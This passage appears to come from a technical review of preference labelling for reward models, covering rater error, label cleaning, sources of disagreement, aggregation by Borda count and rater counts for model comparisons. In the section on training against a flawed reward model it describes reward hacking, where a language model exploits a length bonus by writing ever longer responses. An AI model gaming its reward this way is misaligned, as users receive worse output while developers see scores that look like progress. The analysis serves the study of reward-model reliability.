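None of these experiments compares three labels per item with single labels on three times as many items, but a rough comparison is possible. Reversing 10% of the labels multiplies $1-2e$ by 0.8, and going from a majority of three to a single label, at 73% agreement, multiplies it by 0.79. The 0.9 points of accuracy that Wu's smaller model lost are therefore roughly what a second and third rater would add. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI's summary project that each doubling of the dataset raised accuracy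 by 1.1%, or about 1.7% for tripling it. By these estimates, single labels on new items add more accuracy, as the break-even calculation predicts when items are free. The size of the difference means little because the two figures come from different tasks and models.

New items also need to add information that the existing ones lack. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, larger datasets often brought no improvement on RewardBench, and 10,000 examples from one dataset could beat 140,000 from another. A developer who can only collect more prompts of the same kind may gain little from either more items or more raters.

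### Removing or correcting suspect labels

A developer can also look for wrong labels after collecting the data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong while the language model trains. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, this estimate averaged 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the others. In pairs with one label of each kind, the reversed label had the higher estimate about 73% of the time. These estimates are useful for reducing the weight of doubtful labels, but a developer who deleted every label above some cut-off would also lose many correct ones.

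Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained language models on each cleaned dataset with Direct Preference Optimization, then scored the models' responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The most consistent method checked each label against six public reward models and removed the item if most of them disagreed with the label.

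| Dataset | Original labels | Rejected labels removed | Rejected labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The figures are average rewards, so they are comparable only within a row. Removing the rejected items helped on all four datasets, but reversing their labels was worse on three of them than leaving the data unchanged. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 items and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label doesn't fix such an item, because both responses tend to be bad.

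HelpSteer2, which has several raters per item, gained less from removing mistakes than Anthropic's dataset, which has one rater per item. This fits the idea that using several raters leaves fewer mistakes to remove. But UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, gained least of all, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

In two of the cleaning methods, the developer chooses how much data to remove. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30%, but their results vary a lot. With one method, the average reward on UltraFeedback fell with every increase in the share removed, from 10% to 40%.

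An earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), compared Anthropic's labels with the rankings of eight reward models. About 26% of the labels matched the rankings of at most three models, including 7% that matched none. Three new raters then judged 160 of the items. Among the items where the original label conflicted with all eight models and most of the new raters, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one item, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions, and the original rater chose a response that suggested board games again.

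Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed only the labels that all eight models rejected. In the part of the dataset about harmful requests, they also removed items on which one to three models agreed with the label, because both responses in those items were often bad. They kept the remaining disputed items, many of which reflected differences in taste. GPT-4o rated the resulting language model at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts. This figure counts ties as successes, so two identical models would score at least 50%.

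Both cleaning studies use AI models to decide which labels are wrong, then mostly use other AI models to judge the result. If all these models favour long answers, cleaning will remove labels where the rater preferred a short one, and the evaluation will show this as an improvement. Yeh and Li found high agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and human judgments, but they checked only 50 examples from one dataset.

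### Training hard against a slightly wrong reward model

Small errors in a reward model matter more once a developer trains a language model to maximize the reward model's scores. The simplest way to maximize these scores is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the selected response tends to be both good and overrated.

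Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 64 responses then scores about 3.3 points above average but is only about 1.7 points better. The other half of the apparent gain is error. The real share of the gain equals the reliability of the score, which is calculated with the same formula as for a human rater. Under these assumptions, the quality of the top-scoring response still rises as $N$ grows, but only half as fast as its score. If a few responses have extremely large errors, they will get the highest scores when $N$ is large, and quality can stop rising or fall.

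Wu tested best-of-N with reward models trained on partly reversed labels. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used the reward model trained on the original labels to measure true quality. The more labels Wu had reversed, the smaller the real improvement. With half of them reversed, the labels were pure noise, and choosing the highest-scoring response was no better than choosing at random. Yet the score of the selected response rose with $N$ for every reward model, even that one, so a developer who watched only the score would have thought the responses were steadily improving. Random rater error therefore makes a rising score a less reliable sign of real improvement. The experiment can't show the effect of systematic error, because the reward model used to measure quality was trained on labels from the same raters and shared their biases.

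Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors further than best-of-N can, because it changes the responses the language model writes instead of choosing among existing ones. Suppose the length bonus of 0.41 applies each time a response doubles in length. Raters may have seen only pairs in which one response was at most twice as long as the other. The reward model could still add 0.41 for every further doubling, so the language model could raise its reward by writing eight times as much, even if users would find the responses tiresome. Learning to exploit errors in this way is known as reward hacking.

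The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage. Random rater error shrinks the differences in reward but not the penalty, so the penalty becomes relatively stronger. At 73% agreement, small differences shrink by about a third, which has the same effect as raising $\tau$ by almost half. The language model then changes less than the developer intended. If the developer lowers $\tau$ to compensate, any errors in the rewards also have more influence.

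A reward model can contain errors even when its raters make none. Yan and colleagues built a toy example with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where each prompt has one correct response. For each prompt, a rater who never made a mistake compared the correct response with two randomly chosen wrong ones. The reward model still got some rewards wrong, and the model trained on it ended up far from the best possible behaviour. Yan and colleagues attribute this to disturbances in training and to gaps in the data, which covered only 16 of the 56 possible comparisons between a correct and a wrong response.

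These gaps are another reason to prefer new items to repeat labels. Extra raters make the label on an existing comparison more reliable, but only new items can add kinds of response that are missing from the reward model's training data. Yan and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no new labels. They trained three more reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and combined the main model's score with the lowest score from the other three. With this combined score, the trained model in the toy example found the correct response to every prompt.

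## When disagreement is not error

The formulas for panel size assume that every item has one right answer and that raters miss it only by accident. This is true of only some items, as three examples from PRISM show. PRISM is a public dataset in which people scored the responses of many language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

Liu and colleagues explain their notation with an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. The answer from Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, is Jacob Zuma, and GPT-4's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa. Ramaphosa was in office at the time, so a rater who prefers the Zuma answer has made a mistake. Extra raters make it less likely that this mistake decides the label.

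In another conversation, a user says that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and the model agrees. Some raters may like that, while others want a chatbot to stay out of politics. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a neutral reply. A majority of three raters picks the neutral reply 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. The larger panel is more likely to produce a label that leaves out the other 40%'s view, but it isn't more accurate, because those people haven't made a mistake.

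In the last example, a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. One person scored this exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no real preference about a greeting could produce those scores. If raters have no preference between two greetings, each vote is a coin toss, and so is the majority vote of any panel.

### Five sources of disagreement

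Ghafouri and colleagues draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to sort ratings by how much they reveal about what people want. With ordinary mistakes added, their categories give five sources of disagreement:

| Source | Do more raters help? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes, if the mistakes are independent | Items with known answers |
| Conflicting values | They measure the split but don't settle it | Raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another |
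| Different readings of the criterion | No, the question needs rewriting | Interviews, or separate questions for each possible meaning |
| Preferences made up on the spot | Only if wording and order also vary | The same item reworded or reordered |
| No preference | No | The same item after a delay, or a "no preference" option |

*Beyond Consensus* instead sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the rater. It also separates systematic variation from random variation, because a model can only learn the systematic kind. By that standard, a model can learn both conflicting values and different readings, although a developer would want it to learn only the values.

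Differences in how raters interpret a question are hard to detect because each rater can be perfectly consistent. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three will give the same answers next week, and a larger panel will only produce a more precise average of answers to three different questions. Survey researchers look for this problem by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups that usually give similar ratings diverge on a particular item.

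Instructions can cause raters to disagree. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could follow this instruction by applying company policy, community standards or personal judgment. He suspects that vague instructions partly explain why agreement in RLHF is often low.

People also make up preferences when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time. In a 1971 result that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating. Wu's experiment with swapped responses fits this account. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps, and their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as long as their genuine ones. But some of those explanations still matched the original choice, so not every participant who missed a swap had made up a new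 preference.

A made-up preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose Response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on this preference can be reasonable. But if every rater sees the same wording, its effect is an error they all share, and adding raters won't remove it.

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he reported that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time. Later surveys found that the distribution of answers changes considerably when people can say "I don't know". Similarly, a rater comparing two equally good greetings has to pick one unless the developer allows ties.

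### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings separate inconsistency from stable differences between people in choices as well as in scores. Suppose one rater would pick Response A with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, and that a rater who sees the item again doesn't remember the first answer. Then

$$\text{disagreement between raters} = \text{disagreement with oneself} + \text{average of } (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

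where disagreement with oneself is the average over the two raters. For example, a rater who picks A 90% of the time contradicts themselves on 18% of repeats, and one who picks it 30% of the time does so on 42%, for an average of 30%. The squared difference between them is 0.6², or 36%, so they disagree with each other 66% of the time.

Suppose raters disagree with one another on 27% of pairs. If they give the same answer 80% of the time when they see a pair again, inconsistency accounts for 20 of those 27 percentage points and stable differences between raters account for only 7. The disagreement is then mostly noise, which more labels can solve. If they repeat their answers 95% of the time, inconsistency accounts for 5 points and stable differences for 22. Raters then mostly have firm but different views, and more labels would only measure the division more precisely.

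In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), one of the few preference studies with repeats, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first rated the preferred answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had rated it "slightly better".

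That 68% is no higher than the rate at which different people agree in many preference datasets. But participants could answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the other 32% were not reversals. The standard error is at least 5 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

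Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 5% repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate individual consistency. That is optimistic, because a rater who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. Twenty repeats would be enough to identify someone who clicks at random on easy items, but not to rank ordinary raters reliably.

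Repeating items also fails to detect anything that affects a rater the same way both times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful or distressing work shifts what raters prefer, and that people who work under the same conditions shift together. There is no data on this hypothesis yet. If it is right, raters could be consistent from day to day and agree with their colleagues, yet choose differently after a rest. Testing it would require repeating items under different working conditions.

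### How much inconsistency matters in real ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known finding is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. They conclude that much of current RLHF treats noise as human values. Their examples are convincing, but these two figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

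A search of PRISM for pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. Of the 44, 25 were classified as no preference, including the greeting, 14 as made up on the spot, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. The unsettled view was about the insurrection remark, which the same person scored 63 and 85.

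They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the category, since all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges counted as no preference. But one of their criteria for that category was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the link follows partly from how they defined the category. They classified only inconsistent scores, so the 57% in this category doesn't measure how common such ratings are overall.

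The harm ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). To create the prompts, an AI model rewrote each of 5,692 starting prompts at 11 levels of severity. Li and colleagues then selected 150 of the results, deliberately favouring borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set. One pair consists of two wordings of a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. However, the first reactor prompt averaged 80 and the second 65, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference between them.

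Across the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 36% of the paired scores (240 of 673) as inconsistent. This figure is too high, because in four of the pairs one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, raters gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected.

The two headline figures come from another measure, which doesn't use repeated or reworded items. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

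$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of the rater's scores, picked at random}}$$

Li and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of "weakly structured or absent preferences", but they deliberately varied the severity of the prompts. A careful rater who gave mild privacy questions a 10 and serious ones a 90 could have a ratio near 1. A rater who reacted only to the topic, and gave every self-harm prompt a 90, would look highly consistent.

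This may explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted changed verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and taking the majority's answer on whether a prompt scored above 50. Panels from the consistent half of the raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, as 28 of 150. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore changed only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because 64% of the prompts came from the middle of the severity scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. Splitting the raters into random halves would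 show how many verdicts change by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon RLHF, and they think many judgments about clear differences in quality rest on stable preferences. They acknowledge that others might disagree with the one researcher who decided which of the seven pairs were equivalent. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model. To the objection that inconsistent raters are simply careless, they reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen for inconsistency in advance.

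### What one reward score learns from a divided population

Even if every rater has firm preferences, a standard reward model reduces their preferences to one score per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting ranking follows a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a model that can give each response any score, and a dataset in which every pair of responses is equally common.

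Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each response to each of the others:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average (Borda) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Response B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Response C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

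A majority puts A first, so A would beat either of the others in a direct vote. But the reward model gives B the highest score and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More raters wouldn't change this, since the table already describes the whole population.

B is arguably a good choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. But B wins only because C is in the dataset. Without C, A would win the direct vote against B. The 55% majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would change the averages to 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

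Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. For any one of these prompts, the Borda winner is the response that most people prefer. The theorem applies more directly to datasets like InstructGPT's, which have at least four responses per prompt.

A majority can also outvote people who care much more. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-advice chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose they are 80% of users and each loses 1 point of benefit from an answer that mentions the grant, while each of the rest gains 20. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons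 alone, even with unlimited data. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response could help, provided they use the scale in similar ways.

None of this is a problem when raters differ only through random error. If the variation around the average value follows the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value.

### Predicting the spread of opinion, or one person's view

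A developer can train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that estimates an average and a variance, and another that estimates a probability for each of several score levels. They tested the method on Anthropic's dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion behind each comparison. In the average-and-variance model, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop with the combined data shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

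They then compared safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful output. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they used the version with several score levels and scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, this fell to 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness also fell, by about 2 percentage points.

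However, the conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from raters with different values. The method would predict a wide range if raters were careless too, so a developer would still need repeat ratings to find the cause. The method also needs contested items to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues note that the main release of HelpSteer2 leaves those out.

The alternative is to predict what a particular person would prefer, as Barreto and colleagues' adaptive model does, but that requires a record of who gave each label. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if users are anonymous and may give only one comparison each, it is impossible to sort them into groups and estimate a reward for each.

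Personal details are a poor substitute for a person's own ratings, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Safety models predicted a person's ratings considerably better after Li and colleagues adapted them to that person's judgments.

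Sometimes the user is the only qualified rater, because the question is what that user wants. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers that drew on their own lives. When the model had ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, participants preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42% of the time. Automatic judges chose the personalized answer much more often.

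The reward model built for that study weighs features such as how relevant the memories are and whether the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people who were not in its training data, while existing reward models averaged 58.8%. There is probably room for improvement. If people repeat a strong preference 74% of the time and are equally unsure about every item, predicting each person's usual choice would be right about 85% of the time.

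### Three roles for raters

How many raters a developer needs also depends on why the raters' opinions count. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. He doesn't say how many raters each role requires, but the numbers are quite different.

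When raters stand in for the designers, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, stating that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. One well-trained rater per item can be enough, as long as the designers check a sample. A second or third rater is worth paying for only if the panel then matches the designers more often. The pool can also be small and unrepresentative, since the goal isn't to measure public opinion. But if the designers disagree among themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did on about a quarter of their summary comparisons, extra raters can't determine which answer is right.

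Raters who provide evidence about facts should know the subject. The majority-vote formulas apply to their judgments, and expertise can matter more than the number of raters. If a pharmacist judges answers about medication doses correctly 95% of the time and laypeople do so 70% of the time, one pharmacist is more accurate than a majority vote of seven laypeople, which would be right 87% of the time.

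Evidence can also be about what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive, and collecting it is then like running an opinion poll. Estimating an evenly split opinion to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 randomly chosen people, and collecting more ratings from a pool of 40 can't replace them. An even split is a valid result, and Coyne argues that the developer should keep the percentage instead of reducing it to a majority verdict, and shouldn't use agreement between raters as a measure of quality.

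Authority is the least familiar of the three roles. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The raters have authority because they are a random or representative sample of the public and because the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. Selecting raters who agree with the designers, or removing those who often disagree, would undermine that authority.

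Accuracy can't determine the size of such a panel, because there is no independent standard for the right decision. Representation gives a rough minimum. A random panel of five has a 77% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, and it takes 59 people to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the rest of the panel could outvote the group's one or two members every time, so a developer who wants to protect minorities also has to change the voting rule. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt majority rule for similar reasons.

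Coyne recommends that developers split the judgment of a response into separate questions and choose raters for each. An answer about a drug dose could go to three pharmacists for accuracy and to one trained rater for tone. Someone still has to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy, and Coyne leaves open whether that should be the designers, experts or the public.

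## How many raters a comparison between models needs

A developer comparing two models can usually collect only a fixed number of ratings. With 1,000 ratings, the developer can have 1,000 prompts judged once each or 100 prompts judged ten times each. A mathematical proof and a large study of translations both support judging 1,000 prompts once each, while several recent simulations support using fewer items with more than ten ratings each. Much of the conflict arises because the simulations mostly measure something other than which model people prefer.

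### Many prompts or many votes per prompt

On each prompt, some share of all potential raters would prefer A's response. This share varies between prompts, because each model is better at some things than others. Call its variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, and call the variance of individual votes around it $\sigma^2_{\text{vote}}$. If $N$ prompts get $K$ independent votes each, the average share of votes for A has a variance of

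$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{vote}}}{NK}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms of the variance, while adding votes on the same prompts shrinks only the second. With a fixed total of $T = NK$ votes, the variance is $(K\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{vote}})/T$, which is lowest when each prompt gets one vote ($K = 1$).

In the earlier illustration of the three purposes, one model was better on 60% of prompts and each rater was right 70% of the time, so the better model won 54% of votes. That makes $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ about 0.038 and $\sigma^2_{\text{vote}}$ 0.21. The table shows different ways to allocate 1,000 votes.

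| Votes per prompt | Prompts | Standard error | Standard errors between 54% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.5 |
| 3 | 333 | 1.8 points | 2.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points | 1.6 |
| 25 | 40 | 3.4 points | 1.2 |

Three votes per prompt lose little precision, but 25 votes per prompt more than double the standard error.

As in training, the calculation changes if prompts are expensive. If a new item costs as much as $c$ votes, the best number of votes per item is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2_{\text{vote}}/\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}$, with a minimum of 1. In this example, the best number is about seven when an item costs as much as ten votes.

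Taking a majority vote on each item doesn't help either. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for two classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier if the budget is large enough. When the classifiers disagree, a rater's label is in effect a vote for one of them. A majority vote of three raters widens the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, but the same budget then covers only a third as many items, which raises the standard error by a factor of about 1.7.

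Dorner and Hardt expect the result to hold for small budgets too, and found no exception in nearly five billion numerical checks. It can fail if new items are expensive or if labeling errors systematically favour the worse classifier. The proof assumes that a new rater is drawn at random for every label, so it doesn't cover a study in which a few people provide all the labels.

### A test on real translations

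*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in a repeat. For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

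The translators often ranked the systems differently on individual documents but similarly overall. Two English–Chinese raters' rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all the documents that both had rated. A comparison between models can therefore be reliable even when raters agree little on single items.

Riley and colleagues also found that the same rater should judge every system's translation of a document, which roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with assigning translations freely. A head-to-head vote does this automatically. When raters score responses separately, both models should also get the same prompts, as *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends, because otherwise one model may get easier ones. If prompt difficulty shifts scores by a standard deviation of 1 point, giving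 each model its own 100 prompts adds a standard error of 0.14 points to the gap between their scores, most of which cancels when the models share prompts.

However, the translation study drew all its simulated studies from the same six or seven translators per language pair, so it can't show how much the rankings would change with different translators.

### Simulations that favour more ratings per item

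Two papers by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend more ratings per item. They are by Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, and Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*. Few datasets have both many items and many ratings per item, so the researchers used a simulator:

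1. They take a real dataset with several ratings per item and fit a statistical model to how the ratings vary, both between items and within them.
2. From this model they generate $K$ human ratings for each of $N$ invented items.
3. They generate $K$ responses per item for model A from the same distribution as the human ratings, which makes A an ideal imitation of the raters.
4. They generate $K$ responses per item for model B from a distorted version of that distribution.
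5. They score both models against the human ratings and record the gap.
6. They repeat this many times, then do the same after mixing A's and B's responses so that the models no longer differ. The p-value is how often the gap without a real difference exceeds the gap with one.

For example, suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A labels it toxic 70% of the time. Pandita and colleagues create model B by mixing the human probabilities with random ones. If the random probability for this comment is 20% and gets a weight of 0.3, B labels the comment toxic 55% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2).

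Both papers count a budget as sufficient when this p-value falls below 0.05, which is a fairly lenient standard. If the gaps are normally distributed with equal spread, a single study of that size would find a significant difference in the right direction only about 75% of the time.

Homan and colleagues modeled numerical ratings, including the Stanford toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures, such as mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the raters' mean rating. With 1,000 items, reaching statistical significance on this measure took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. For a fixed budget, they found that up to 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

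Pandita and colleagues modeled answers that fall into categories. They used the toxicity data again, along with three other datasets. DICES has 350 conversations with chatbots, which 123 people rated for safety. D3code has 4,554 texts, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The Jobs data has 2,000 tweets about work, each labeled by five raters. The researchers tested totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item.

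The results depend on the measure. Majority accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation is how far the distribution of the model's answers is from the distribution of the raters' answers. For a distortion of 0.3, the table gives the smallest budget that reached significance and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

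| Dataset | Budget, majority accuracy | Ratings per item | Budget, total variation | Ratings per item | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | about 6 |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

On every dataset, 1,000 or fewer ratings in total were enough for at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. For majority accuracy, adding items usually helped more than adding ratings per item.

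In the Google Research blog post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this as a finding that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. That is true mainly for measures of the whole spread of raters' opinions. For majority accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets.

### A benchmark with one item

Developers shouldn't copy these designs, because the numbers of items in the table's last column, such as eight comments or one tweet, are too small for choosing between real models. A few items are enough in the simulator because model B has the same degree of distortion on every item, and A is worse only by chance. Real models usually have different strengths, so A may write better code while B writes better poems. The $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ term in the variance formula accounts for such differences, and it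 is the reason to use more prompts.

Measuring a model by its average distance from the human rating also favours large panels. Suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B's responses average 0.3 points too high on every item. With one human rating and one model response per item, the ideal model A is off by 1.13 points on average, because people differ, and B is off by 1.15. With 25 of each per item, A's mean response is off from the mean human rating by 0.23 points and B's by 0.34. The gap between the models is then more than four times as large. For a fixed total number of ratings, the standard error of the gap stays roughly the same, so large panels detect the difference more easily. This advantage doesn't apply to win rates, which are plain averages of votes.

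Large panels were not clearly better, even for total variation. Pandita and colleagues report how often A came out ahead on the toxicity data, at a distortion of 0.2, when they divided 2,500 ratings in different ways.

| Ratings per item | Items | A ahead on majority accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
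| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Collecting one rating on each of 2,500 comments worked almost exactly as well as collecting 250 ratings on each of ten comments. When the metric was majority accuracy, however, having many raters per comment did much worse. Taking the majority of many responses hides model B's distortion, and ties are probably common with only ten comments.

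None of the simulated data are preferences between two responses. The simulated models also give as many responses per item as there are raters, whereas many evaluations collect only one from each model. Homan and colleagues suggest modeling the ratings each model receives for generated text, but they don't test this. Pandita and colleagues say they couldn't afford to check their results against newly collected ratings. The case for many ratings per item is strongest when a developer wants a model to reproduce the range of human opinion, because a single rating can't show that people disagree.

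### When the same people rate many items

Both simulators generate each item's ratings independently, as if every item had new raters. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), drops this assumption by resampling real ratings and keeping track of who gave them.

In DICES, all 123 people rated all 350 conversations, so Pandita and colleagues could compare drawing new raters for each conversation with keeping one set of raters throughout. For majority accuracy with 5,000 ratings, keeping the same raters increased the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. When the difference between the models was smaller, 25,000 ratings were enough with new raters for each conversation, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout.

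The toxicity raters had worked in batches of 20 comments. When the researchers accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for majority accuracy and three other measures, and doubled for three more. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating can therefore make a comparison look much more certain than it is.

To include this effect, the variance formula needs a third term:

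$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

Here $R$ is the number of people in the rater pool, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is how much people differ in how often they favour A. The middle term shrinks only when more people are added to the pool.

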